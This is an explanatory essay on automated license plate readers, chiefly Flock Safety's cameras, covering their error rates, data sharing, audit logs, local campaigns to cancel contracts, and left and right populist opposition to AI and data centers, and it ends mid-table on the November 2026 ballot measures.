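# Grassroots distrust of automated authority and the politics of AI oversight

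## What automated authority is and how a license plate camera exercises it

Automated authority is power that someone exercises over people through software. The software may watch people, score them, flag them or decide their cases, with or without a human approving each result. Governments use it to look for stolen cars, select benefit claims for fraud checks and grade exams. AI oversight means the laws, contracts, audits, courts and public bodies that can check, limit or stop an AI system. In the United States, much of the recent argument about both concerns automated license plate readers (ALPRs), roadside cameras that read the plate of every passing car, store each sighting and alert the police to wanted vehicles.

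Four groups carry on most of this argument. Local opponents are residents and civil liberties groups who campaign against particular systems in their own towns. Populists, on the left and the right, see politics as a conflict between ordinary people and a self-interested ruling elite that includes the owners of large technology companies. Safety advocates want above all to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier AI, the most capable current models, which a few companies build. Defenders, including police chiefs, vendors and some city officials, want to keep the tools, with rules for their use.

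### Watching, scoring and deciding

The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) starts from an old notion of power, in which Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do what he would not otherwise do. She can do this by harming or helping him, changing his options, or shaping what he believes and wants. Software lets its operators do all of this with little effort. On Lazar's account, a system that only applies rules fixed in advance is a tool, and the people who put it in place hold the power. He thinks a system may itself hold power if its behavior comes from its own learning and it works too fast and too widely for its makers to control. A license plate camera is a tool in this sense, but safety advocates worry about systems that would hold power themselves.

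*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) defines automated authority to cover systems that automate decisions about people "either wholly or in part", and it assigns the power both to the officials who use a system and to the firms that design it. Both matter for license plate cameras, because a town's police and a distant vendor each control part of what happens to a driver's data.

Systems that watch collect a record of what people do. A camera may never affect a particular driver, and its power lies in what somebody can look up later. Systems that score or flag sort people and refer some of them to an official, who decides only about the people the software picked. Welfare offices use such systems to detect fraud, and the European Union uses them to screen the airline booking records of millions of travelers for possible terrorists. Systems that decide produce the outcome itself,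 such as a grade or the end of a benefit payment, and the result can reach the person without anyone looking at the case first.

One product can do more than one of these things. A license plate reader watches every driver and flags a few, and a police officer decides how to respond.

### From photograph to traffic stop

Most of the recent dispute concerns one vendor, Flock Safety of Atlanta, which has more than 120,000 cameras across the country, as Axios reported in *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*. The camera photographs each car that passes, usually from behind, and records the date, time and place, without a person choosing which cars to photograph. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) uses cameras from three vendors, which made 210,568,103 plate reads in August and September 2025, or about 3.5 million a day, according to the LAPD Office of the Inspector General's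 *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026).

Software then turns the picture into text. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley (2026), explained in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that the company trains its models on plate designs from all 50 states, gives every read a confidence score, and holds back low-confidence reads so they never become alerts. The software also records the car's make and color, and details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker, so an officer without a plate number can still search for it.

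Next the system compares the plate text with a hot list of wanted or stolen vehicles. According to the ACLU of Indiana, Flock checks plates against state police lists and the FBI's national crime database, and lets private camera owners add their own lists. People write these lists and have to remove entries from them. Los Angeles uses three lists. A car stays on the state's list until the agency that entered it removes it, the LAPD's own manual entries expire after three days, and the county sheriff's entries do not expire automatically.

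A license plate camera system can send an alert when only part of a plate matches. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) quotes an explanation of one wrong alert, in which officers were looking for 34 DTM and the car's plate was 34 10 DTM. Police departments want alerts on partial matches because they sometimes have only part of a plate at first. The officer is supposed to notice when the plates differ.

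A person becomes involved once the system issues an alert. In Los Angeles, the alert appears on the patrol car's computer, and the officer has to look up why the plate is on the list. Department policy requires officers to "attempt to verify" the record before a stop. The Roseville Police Department, near Sacramento, describes a longer routine. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed the car whether the car is still wanted. An officer then finds the car, reads the plate in person and repeats the number to the dispatcher. The officer may make the stop only if everything matches and the violation is still active.

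A stop prompted by an alert can be frightening, since an officer who expects a car thief may call for backup, draw a weapon and order everyone out of the car. The LAPD inspector general found that 68 stops over two months began with an alert and ended in arrest, and that officers used these high-risk tactics in 46 of them. Alerts also led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles in the same period.

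### Storage and later searches

The ACLU of Indiana contrasts Flock's network with a simpler design that checks each plate against a local list and deletes the data when nothing matches. Flock's system keeps every sighting. Its default retention period was 30 days until August 2026, when the company cut it to seven for new customers and let existing ones keep the periods they had chosen. Roseville keeps its data for 60 days, and the LAPD keeps its data for five years.

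Stored data can be searched, sometimes by police a thousand miles away. Each Flock customer can share its data with specific agencies, its state, the whole country or no one. Flock told a US senator that three-quarters of its police customers had joined its national lookup tool. The ACLU reported that data sharing by Massachusetts police let some 7,000 organizations search the movements of the state's residents.

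Researchers at the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) traced how such searches reached data in their state, where the law bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement. UWCHR's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) found that at least eight local agencies had shared data directly with the US Border Patrol, a route it called the "front door". The Border Patrol also used a "back door" to search the data of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorized it. The researchers could not establish whether Flock had opened this route or whether local staff had ticked a box for national sharing without understanding what it did. In a "side door" search, an officer with lawful access runs the search as a favor to a federal agency, which needs no account of its own.

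Flock has since ended its pilot programs with federal agencies and removed those agencies from the statewide and national lookup tools, but past searches remained a problem. Mission Local (2026) reported that a June 2026 audit by San Francisco police found that federal and out-of-state agencies had improperly searched the city's data.

The check on these searches is the audit log, which records who searched, when, for which plate and for what stated reason. It depends on users entering their reasons honestly. One Texas search that reached cameras in Prosser, Washington, gave the reason "had an abortion, search for female", but many entries hold only a word such as "investigation". Somebody also has to read the log. In Mountain View, California, more than 250 agencies made about 600,000 unauthorized searches over more than a year while nobody reviewed it, according to *Police Accountability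 Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), a set of letters from the civilian body that advises the nearby city of Berkeley. Flock now plans to require a case number for every search and to lock out users whose searches look abnormal.

### Who owns the data

Flock Safety says in *Customers Own and Control Their Flock Data* (2026) that customers control their data and decide who sees it, and that sharing is off by default. The Berkeley board disputes the claim about defaults. By its account, Flock repeatedly turned on statewide and national lookup without telling the departments concerned.

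The vendor can also keep a good deal of control over data that the customer owns on paper. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, found that Flock's standard terms of February 2026 call the customer the owner but give Flock the exclusive right to decide how, when and in what format the customer can access the data. They also give Flock a perpetual right to use customer data to improve its services, even after the contract ends. Berkeley's proposed agreement limited a similar license to anonymized data, but the board doubted that the data would stay anonymous, because a plate scan with a place and a time is easy to tie back to a person. Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025) also reserves a right to disclose data on a "good faith belief" that legal process, security or fraud prevention requires it.

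In Los Angeles, a 2023 memorandum let Flock keep the right to any recordings and use them for any purpose. A January 2025 memorandum for 50 cameras loaned after the Palisades fire instead made the LAPD the "sole and exclusive owner" of the recordings. The inspector general also found no written agreement on how Flock should secure the data from another vendor's cameras, which officers search through Flock's software.

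### Why so many alerts can be wrong

Suppose, with invented figures, that a town's cameras read 100,000 plates a day and that 100 of these belong to wanted cars. The system catches all 100, but it also wrongly matches one in every 1,000 of the other 99,900 plates, which produces about 100 false alerts. Even with this low error rate, about half of the alerts an officer receives point to innocent drivers.

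The share of alerts that are wrong depends as much on how rare wanted cars are as on how well the software reads plates. For *N* plates, of which *w* are wanted, and a false match rate of *f*, that share is *f*(*N* − *w*) / [*w* + *f*(*N* − *w*)]. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time and then both, again with invented figures.

| Wanted plates per 100,000 | Rate of false matches | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
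|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | 91% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 50% |

The same arithmetic applies to any system that screens a whole population for something rare. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) estimates 500,000 false positives a year among European air passengers if the screening is 99.9 percent accurate.

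Real error rates for plate readers are scarce, but Roseville's police reported that 1,011 of 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles, or 71 percent, were misreads. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* dates the alerts to 2023 and 2024. Its full headline gives 29 percent as the share of plates read correctly, which overstates the fault because the figure covers only alerts. Most misreads match nothing on a hot list and go unnoticed. By the department's count, none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

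Langley gives a far lower figure of fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts. At that rate, Roseville should have seen no misreads. The software may have improved since 2024, but this count cannot be used as an error rate because it leaves out every wrong alert that an officer dismissed without telling the company.

Human checks on plate readers sometimes fail. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) lists 27 cases since 2018 in which police stopped or arrested the wrong person after a stationary plate reader flagged a car, and the list has since grown. The institute is a law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras, and it drew on press reports and court records, so its tally shows how such stops happen but not how common they are. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns before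 they realized the mistake. In Española, New Mexico, officers handcuffed a 12-year-old after a camera read a 2 as a 7, according to a lawsuit reported by CBS News.

Only about a third of the institute's cases began with a machine error. In the others, officers had typed in the wrong plate, misread the system's output or left a recovered car on the list. Los Angeles had the same problem on a larger scale. In 161 alerts over two months, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but the car turned out not to be stolen. A better camera would not have prevented any of these alerts, which numbered nearly one for every two stolen cars recovered.

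### Where oversight can act

A city controls a plate reader most directly through its contract with the vendor, which can set how long data is kept, who may search it and what happens after a breach. Berkeley's proposed agreement capped Flock's total liability at one year's fees, roughly $65,000 to $80,000 per program, and let the city leave early only if it could prove a material breach. A city can also decline to renew. By mid-August 2026, more than 50 agencies or localities had canceled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off cameras that year, according to opponents' count.

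State law can bind agencies that a city's contract cannot. California forbids its police to share plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, and its attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 for doing so. But the LAPD inspector general noted that the state's 2015 statute on plate readers does not create a full system of statewide oversight. One state's law also cannot easily govern how a deputy in another state uses data the deputy can already access.

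National law could limit the cameras, and Republican representatives filed at least two bills to restrict them in July 2026, as Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better...*. Federal courts can also set limits under the Constitution, though in January 2026 a court upheld the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, and the residents who had sued said they would appeal. A national rule can also take power away from towns and states through preemption, in which a higher government's laws override a lower one's.

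## Local opponents: why they want the systems removed and how they gather evidence

Many of the towns that canceled their license plate cameras did so after residents complained, and some of those residents had never spoken at a council meeting before. Opponents object that nobody voted for the cameras, that a record of everyone's movements could be misused, that police use the data for new purposes, and that drivers harmed by mistakes have little chance to contest them. They take much of their evidence from public records, which they request, search and publish themselves.

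### The case against the cameras

In 2023 the Texas legislature voted unanimously to add $1 a year to the cost of car insurance to combat catalytic converter theft. The law did not mention license plate readers, and the bill's author and House sponsor have since said that nobody discussed cameras at the time. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that a little-known state agency nevertheless devoted at least $30 million of the money to some 3,200 Flock cameras. The agency's chair, Miguel Rodriguez, proposed putting state police cameras on state land in towns that did not want them, saying, "There's nothing that they can tell us."

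Many Texas councils and county commissions approved these grants in public meetings, so the complaint that nobody voted is too broad. But officials did not always know what they had agreed to. Police in Syracuse, New York, inadvertently shared their data through Flock's national system, and other agencies searched that data 4.4 million times in a year, according to the ACLU's *How to Fight Deployment of Flock* (2026). The city canceled its contract when it found out.

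Opponents also argue that a searchable record of people's movements will tempt some of those with access to misuse it. The Washington Post counted at least 69 police officials accused of, charged with or convicted of misusing plate readers, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeFlock started from one man's curiosity* (2026). Truthout's *Resistance to Flock Cameras and Police Surveillance Is Exploding* (2026) cites at least 16 cases, collected by the Institute for Justice, in which officers lost their jobs after using the data to stalk partners or former partners. Most of these cases came to light because victims complained, and internal investigations uncovered only a few. Neither count shows how common misuse is, because thousands of agencies use the cameras and nobody knows how many improper searches go unnoticed.

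Opponents also worry that systems bought for one purpose will be used for another. Dallas police worked with the Department of Homeland Security to find a man wanted for making cocaine by studying which cameras he regularly passed. The catalytic converter money had helped buy those cameras. Few people would object to that arrest, but the same method works on anyone who drives. In Cleveland, journalists found 160 immigration-related searches in a single month of audit logs, after city officials had assured residents that protections would prevent them. The ACLU says a federal agency used plate readers to identify people at a gun show, which helps explain why the opposition includes conservatives.

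A driver usually learns of a mistake only when the police act on it. In June 2026, four officers in Plymouth, Minnesota, boxed in Joel Feder and his wife after Flock cameras had wrongly tracked their car for days. Feder (2026) recounts in *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped* that the police chief had prepared a slide about the stop by the time the city council voted to cancel the contract. Most drivers could not respond as Feder did. He is a car journalist, so he could publish his account, and Flock's chief executive gave him an interview. Feder acknowledges that human error contributed to the stop, but says the cameras compounded it.

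Better training and tighter access might reduce all of these harms, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that they would not be enough. In its view, collecting everyone's movements regardless of suspicion is itself harmful, so the cameras would be intolerable even if nobody misused the data.

### Remove the cameras or restrict them

Will Freeman, a software engineer from Huntsville, Alabama, started DeFlock, the best-known group in the campaign, as a map of the cameras. He had noticed them on a drive across the country in 2024 and thought officials should have consulted the public before installing them. Only five to ten people run DeFlock, but it now helps residents across the country challenge their towns' contracts. Freeman dismisses the vendor's recent safeguards as "symbolic", pointing out that officers who abused the system have entered legitimate-looking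 case numbers before.

Some people who use the DeFlock name take a softer line. Hannah Foust, who founded DeFlock Carrollton in Texas, told the Tribune that she was open to several solutions, including state legislation, once the city explained what its system could do. *Why Some Cities Are Pulling the Plug on ALPRs* (2026), published by a separate website called DeFlock The USA, asks for clear rules, independent oversight and an option to walk away, but does not ask cities to reject all public safety tools.

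The Institute for Justice, the law firm that also tracks wrongful stops, wants police to get a warrant before they search stored plate data. Its lawyer Michael Soyfer said in August 2026 that without one, "half measures" by the vendor would do nothing to protect innocent people. A warrant rule would leave the cameras and stored data in place, but an officer would have to persuade a judge that there was good reason for a search. Today, the officer may only need to type a word into a box.

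The institute is pressing this argument in two federal lawsuits. In Norfolk, Virginia, it represents two residents who argue that the city's more than 170 cameras create a detailed map of each driver's movements, and that searching it without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The judge, Mark Davis, found too little evidence that the system tracked drivers in that much detail, but warned that advances in the technology could make it unconstitutional. In San Jose, California, the institute is challenging a network of nearly 500 readers that lets any city officer follow a driver's movements over 30 days. EFF and the ACLU of Northern California are separately suing San Jose under the state constitution over more than 100,000 warrantless searches a year.

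The ACLU works both to remove the systems and to restrict their use. Its template for councils, *Resolution to end municipality's relationship with Flock* (2026), would suspend all use of the system immediately and end the contract, ideally within four weeks. For towns where opponents cannot win that vote, the group's guide offers contract language on how long police keep the data, who receives it and which watchlists the cameras check. It recommends checking only local lists, and cites a New Hampshire law that requires police to delete plate data unconnected to a crime within three minutes.

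This second track worries opponents who think reform makes surveillance legitimate. A council that has adopted safeguards can tell residents it has dealt with their concerns, and the cameras then become harder to remove. Freeman says the vendor designs its changes to "ease people's fears". In Asheville, North Carolina, the council passed a broadly worded resolution on civil liberties in May 2026. It also voted 6–1 for a police center with a wall of screens and moved toward a contract with Axon, one of Flock's competitors.

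Safeguards can also fail when a town has set them up properly. Pflugerville, Texas, had set its system to block statewide and national sharing. But a resident's records request showed that over six months, 459 outside organizations had run nearly 1.6 million searches that included the town's cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas*. The city had authorized only 83 agencies. A city spokesperson said that Flock had recently disclosed a bug and that the company's monthly reports had not shown the outside searches, according to Tech Brew's *How 1 town's Flock data reached 459 agencies*. The council voted unanimously to end the contract.

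Supporters of reform reply that a ban may be out of reach and that drivers need protection in the meantime. *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, calls an outright ban unworkable and unnecessary and recommends requiring warrants. The law professor Catherine Crump calls the cameras a tool of mass surveillance but does not oppose them if police use them well. EFF itself supports warrant rules and deletion deadlines while it works to remove the cameras, because these limits reduce the harm from existing systems. A state law also binds whichever company a town hires next. The opponents' best evidence also depends on a safeguard, since Pflugerville's residents learned about the searches because the system kept an audit log and state law let them request it.

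The worry about legitimacy applies more to some reforms than to others. A three-minute deletion rule leaves almost no record to search, so it addresses most of EFF's objection to stored location data while still letting police look for stolen cars. A case-number rule or a promise about sharing leaves the record intact and depends on people following the rules and software working as intended. A warrant rule falls between these because it limits searches but not collection.

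### How residents collect the evidence

Opponents usually start gathering evidence by mapping the cameras. Volunteers add the ones they see to OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit, and DeFlock displays them. OpenStreetMap already held thousands of license plate readers before DeFlock began, and its editors look for and undo vandalism, according to DeFlock's *Why we use OpenStreetMap*. The DeFlock map held about 16,000 readers in February 2025, when Flock demanded that Freeman stop using the name, claiming that the project diluted its trademark. EFF, representing Freeman, rejected the demand on free speech grounds (EFF, *Anti-Surveillance Mapmaker Refuses Flock Safety's Cease and Desist Demand*, 2025). By August 2026 DeFlock put the number of readers on American streets at more than 130,000.

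Residents can also notice what official records miss. According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board, police in Eugene, Oregon, learned from a community member that Flock had reactivated a camera the police had ordered shut down.

Next, residents use state public records laws to request the contract, the list of agencies that share the data and the audit log. Some towns post their logs online, but others resist releasing records. High charges have hindered requests in Texas, according to *Texas Flock records are harder to get and more expensive* (Runnels, 2026). North Richland Hills, near Fort Worth, quoted a price of $2.3 million, according to Hill Country News' *Texas city charges $2 million for Flock records* (2026).

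A search log can run to millions of lines, so volunteers sort it by user, plate, time and stated reason. They look for vague reasons, repeated searches for one plate and searches by agencies that should not have access. In Austin, data sent to council members showed that 10 to 20 percent of searches lacked the clear reason or case number that a city ordinance required, The Barbed Wire reported.

The website HaveIBeenFlocked combines logs from many places and lets drivers check their own plates. One Milwaukee driver found searches by a former partner who was a police officer. Investigators then identified 179 improper searches, and the officer had given "investigation" as the reason for each. He resigned, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received a year's probation and a $500 fine, according to FOX6 News' *Flock search misuse* (2026). The site's data led to a conviction that the department's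 own audits had not produced, and the department made every user reapply for access.

A blank result on the site proves little because, as TechSpot points out, the site holds only the logs that someone has released. The site also cannot show whether a camera has photographed a car.

Publishing the logs also creates a privacy problem. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that some released files included the plates of people whom police had searched for. The site's creator, Cris van Pelt, defends publishing the plates in *Sunlight for the Surveillers*. He argues that unredacted logs are the only working check on abuse, and cites a suspected stalking case in Joplin, Missouri, that readers of the logs found after official oversight had missed it for 14 months. The Milwaukee case supports him, since the victim needed to find a specific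 plate. But the same files can reveal a suspect, a witness or a stalking victim to anyone who knows the car. Flock has pressed the site's web hosts to act against it and has sharply reduced the information in its audit logs.

Finally, residents publish their findings and take them to a council meeting, where each speaker may have only a few minutes. The council's own records are harder for it to ignore than a general fear of surveillance.

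### A case from Dunwoody, Georgia

In December 2025 Jason Hunyar, who lives in the Atlanta suburb of Dunwoody, watched a YouTube video whose maker had viewed Flock cameras remotely, through an interface he said he had found with an ordinary search engine. One of the cameras overlooked a trail where Hunyar and his wife had walked, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody City Council votes to defer Flock contract over data use concerns* (2026). Hunyar had never filed a records request before, but by late March he had filed about 35.

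In January 2026 Hunyar found that city police had given outside agencies access to private cameras at the Marcus Jewish Community Center, which shares its video with the police. The city's system labeled that network "DO NOT SHARE". Hunyar told the police chief, and the access appears to have ended the next day.

He then obtained a log of activity in the city's Flock system from January 2025 to March 2026. It showed that Flock sales employees had opened cameras in the community center's gym, pool and gymnastics room. One vice president had viewed live or recorded footage 185 times. In *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?*, Hunyar (2026) accused the staff of spying on children and urged residents to attend the council's meeting on April 13.

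Mayor Lynn Deutsch said she was "concerned and perplexed". She had learned that the employees were using the cameras for a possible sales call with another police agency. She said that Flock would stop using Dunwoody for demonstrations and that the community center had received an apology. Residents had won better terms in a new master agreement, which barred Flock from training its models on the city's data and required it to report security breaches. Thirteen of the 15 people who spoke that night opposed Flock, but the council unanimously approved a one-year, $15,000 contract for the company's emergency call software, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody approves Flock contract after delays over security and privacy concerns* (2026).

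Flock confirmed Hunyar's main factual claim, telling the technology news site 404 Media that its employees had viewed the footage. Its website had stated that "nobody from Flock Safety is accessing or monitoring your footage". The company said Dunwoody belonged to a program in which cities authorize selected Flock employees to demonstrate products. It later said it would train staff to hold demonstrations in more public places, such as retail parking lots.

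The log does not support Hunyar's accusation of spying. It records when somebody opens a live camera but not when they close it, as he acknowledges. He stresses that one salesman opened a pool camera and then did nothing else in the system for three and a half hours, but the man may have closed the picture after a few seconds. He had opened four cameras in 54 seconds, which fits a demonstration at least as well as spying. The evidence for a demonstration is also incomplete, because it rests on the word of Flock and the city. The accusation still harmed the named employees. Flock complained that people online were calling them predators, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*.

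Hunyar also counted 1,271 outside agencies with permission to watch Dunwoody's live video, after a police lieutenant had told the council that only two could. He found no log entry of an outside agency watching, but he could not tell whether none had watched or the log had failed to record it. Readers cannot check his counts directly because he withheld the file to protect personal information that the city had not removed, but another resident or a reporter could request the same log.

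### What professional newsrooms added

Hunyar had documents, but 404 Media got the company to confirm the access and explain it. Reporters can also spend months on records that no single resident would think to request. The Texas agency does not itemize how much of its grant money buys Flock cameras, so the Tribune's reporters matched grants to cameras using the agency's meeting records, along with documents and discussions from 101 city councils and county commissions. They identified 95 grants that paid for the cameras. Another 124 lacked clear public documentation of what the money had bought, so the $30 million total is probably an undercount.

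Governor Greg Abbott's office paused state funding for local Flock cameras after the Tribune asked about its findings. Within a month, agencies had unplugged at least 900 cameras, Runnels (2026) reported in *At least 900 Flock cameras have been unplugged in Texas*. Flock does not disclose how many cameras it has in Texas, so the Tribune used a count of about 13,000 by DeFlock's volunteers to estimate that the insurance fee had paid for one in four.

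404 Media had done more than any other outlet to show what the audit logs could reveal. In 2025 it reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched 83,000 cameras for a woman suspected of ending a pregnancy with medication. This was the search that reached Prosser, Washington. Flock cited the sheriff's denials and called the story "clickbait", but documents later showed that deputies had been looking into the abortion. A volunteer with only the log would have known the stated reason for the search but could not have rebutted the sheriff's denial.

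### Where volunteers and their supporters went wrong

Many readers misinterpret these large search counts. The Texas search covered 6,809 separate camera networks, so one query by one deputy could appear in thousands of towns' logs. Hunyar later found that more than 17 million searches had included Dunwoody's data, 961,395 of them by Houston police, WSB-TV reported. The figure shows how many searches could have returned a Dunwoody driver's movements, which is a serious finding, but it doesn't mean Houston officers were looking for Dunwoody residents each time.

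Volunteer trackers go out of date, too. In November 2026, seven months after the Dunwoody council's vote, DeFlock The USA's *Flock & ALPR Cameras in Dunwoody, GA* still listed the city's Flock contract as paused. The page also gave two totals for the cameras nearby, 141 and 146. Its camera reports include a sensible warning that a newly reported camera may have been installed long before.

Some people confuse Flock's cameras with speed and red-light cameras, which photograph a car only when its driver appears to break the law and which cities use to reduce crashes. *'Flock Off'* (2026), from Streetsblog USA, a news site that favors safer streets, describes an angry driver who blamed Flock for a speeding ticket, although Flock does not issue them. It warns that a planned bill in Congress against "Flock (and other style) cameras" might also cover traffic cameras that save lives. EFF explicitly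 distinguishes the two kinds of camera and limits its case to systems that track everyone. But police have blurred the distinction, as when a Georgia state trooper used a Flock camera in December 2025 to ticket a motorcyclist for holding a phone.

### Vandalism

Some opponents have attacked the cameras. Anderson's (2026) review of local news, in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, found that people had vandalized them in at least 36 states by August 2026. They sawed down poles, shot at cameras, covered them in paint and drove cars into them. Langley, Flock's chief executive, said that people were committing felonies without understanding it, and told critics to go to their city councils.

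DeFlock's organizers offered legal alternatives that month during a week of protests and teaching events, for which they said more than 25,000 people had registered. In Crystal, Minnesota, Brady O'Rourke blocks a camera's view without damaging it. A few times a week he holds up a sign on a snow rake in front of it and waves at passing drivers. The city's police stopped using Flock in September, after residents raised privacy concerns.

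Vandalism has sometimes preceded removal. Axios' *Behind Austin's Flock blowback* (2026) reported that the sheriff of Burnet County, Texas, ordered all the county's Flock cameras taken down after people damaged several and residents complained. Greenport, New York, let its contract lapse after vandalism and an intense public debate. It is unclear whether the vandalism or the lawful opposition mattered more in either place.

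The Institute for Justice (2026) keeps a database of canceled contracts, which listed 284 local governments and their reasons by October 22, 2026. Among about 90 entries from September and October, only Greenport's mentions vandalism. Most of the others cite residents' objections, cost, lost funding or distrust of the company. Officials may be reluctant to admit that vandals influenced them, but the pattern suggests that complaints, records and votes were the main causes of the cancellations. Destroyed cameras also let Langley talk about opponents' crimes when reporters asked him about misuse by police.

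## Populists on the left and right: AI as rule by unaccountable owners

Local opponents usually campaign against one system in one town. Populists argue more broadly that the cameras, data centers and AI models all serve the same small group of owners, and that these owners never asked anyone's permission. Populism, the politics of ordinary people against a self-serving elite, implies no particular view of taxes, markets or borders. Socialists and nationalists can therefore both be populists, and they now make much the same complaint about AI. Many people who vote with them are not populists. A resident may oppose a data center because of its noise, for example, without believing that a self-serving elite runs the country.

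### The argument from consent

Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, reports that the columnist Ezra Klein calls this outlook "AI populism". Its adherents see AI as "an elite political project to be resisted" as well as a new technology. They believe that a few companies decide what to build and how fast, that allies in government help them, and that everyone else faces lost jobs, higher bills, less privacy and less control over their own towns as a result. Josh Chavez, who installs heating and cooling equipment in West Texas, made this argument about license plate cameras. He told the Associated Press that the government was seeking more power in partnership with technology companies seeking more money, "all at the expense of us."

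Critics can object that nobody votes on most new products and that people took up AI willingly, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months of its launch in 2022. Populists can answer that choosing to use a chatbot is different from having one reject your job application, or from paying for the power lines that supply it. Wooldridge (2026), in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, is wary of the populists but largely agrees with them here. He thinks the loss of agency is the largest problem, because software now makes decisions that people cannot argue with. He adds that technology executives have made themselves targets by warning of terrible consequences and going ahead anyway.

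The populists' best evidence that government is helping to impose AI is that House Republicans tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating it. This would have taken decisions about AI away from the officials voters can most easily reach.

Their economic evidence is weaker. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, points out in The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026) that workers' share of the economy fell from above 65 percent in 1947 to a record low of 52.9 percent in mid-2026. Most of that fall came before ChatGPT, so AI cannot have caused it. But the figure helps explain why voters who already felt cheated would expect AI's gains to go to somebody else.

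### Sanders, Bannon and DeSantis

On the left, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, calls the owners of the AI companies oligarchs. He wants workers to share in the gains and the public to have a say in what the companies build. In October 2025 his committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. That estimate deserves little weight because the staff produced it by asking ChatGPT to judge each occupation. They also proposed remedies that do not depend on the estimate, including a 32-hour week without loss of pay, seats for workers on company boards and a tax on companies that replace people with machines. In December 2025 Sanders called for a national halt to data center construction, which he said would give democracy a chance to catch up.

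Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist and now the host of the podcast *War Room*, gives the nationalist version. He insists that Americans are citizens and not supplicants. Citizens can demand a law instead of hoping that a company or a president will be generous. This puts Bannon at odds with Trump, who wants faster AI development. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Bannon and Sanders both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington in September 2026, and agreed that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington is moving too slowly.

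Ron DeSantis, Florida's outgoing Republican governor, directs more of his anger at the state. He says he wants to prevent a "digital surveillance state", and *'None of the government's damn business'* (Altus, 2026) takes its title from his objection to surveillance on the highways. His administration ordered license plate readers off state roads at the start of September. But he had reportedly approved millions of dollars for the readers, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis bans license plate readers on state roads* (2026). He also seems to have confused the readers with cameras that issue tickets. Sexton (2026), in *Flock cameras*, reported his view that only police officers should issue tickets, but Flock's readers do not issue them.

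### The state, the market and immigration enforcement

Sanders wants a larger federal government that taxes the owners and strengthens unions. Bannon has also called for higher taxes on the rich and praised antitrust action against technology companies, but he has spent years attacking the federal agencies that would have to enforce such rules. DeSantis prefers to act through the states. In December 2025 he proposed letting Florida's local governments refuse large data centers and barring utilities from passing the centers' costs on to residents. The proposal would protect towns and utility customers without changing who owns the companies.

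The sharpest disagreement is over immigration. Sanders opposes the Trump administration's deportation campaign, Bannon wants mass deportations, and DeSantis has pushed Florida's police to work with federal immigration agents. Many local opponents turned against license plate readers because agencies had used them for immigration searches. A right-wing populist may object to tracking citizens but still want officers to find people who are in the country illegally. All three men could therefore support removing a camera but disagree about who may search its data until then.

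Immigration also divides populists over whom to blame. Reich accuses Trump's Republicans of directing popular anger at immigrants and minorities instead of corporate elites, and says most Democrats avoided criticizing those elites too. But Bannon and Sanders have both attacked the H-1B visa, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreign workers, as a way to undercut American wages.

### The data center votes of November 2026

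Data centers gave voters something they could reject directly. In April 2026 Port Washington, a Milwaukee suburb where a company was building a data center campus, voted by about two to one to restrict future ones. In *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, Katzenberger (2026) reported that supporters hoped other towns would copy the measure, and many did.

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and opponents of data centers won 40 of them, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) lists 47 measures, 21 of them in Ohio, and opponents won all but the same one. About 73 percent of the roughly 260,000 votes on those 47 measures favored restrictions.

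The city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for a data center. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn all four rezonings, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, approved an outright ban. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Piqua's voters also recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed the project.

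The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects. The ballot wording did not mention data centers. The vote shows only that a few hundred people did not want an extra procedure, though the industry counts it as a win.

The wording made a difference elsewhere too, as Lundry's averages show.

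| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
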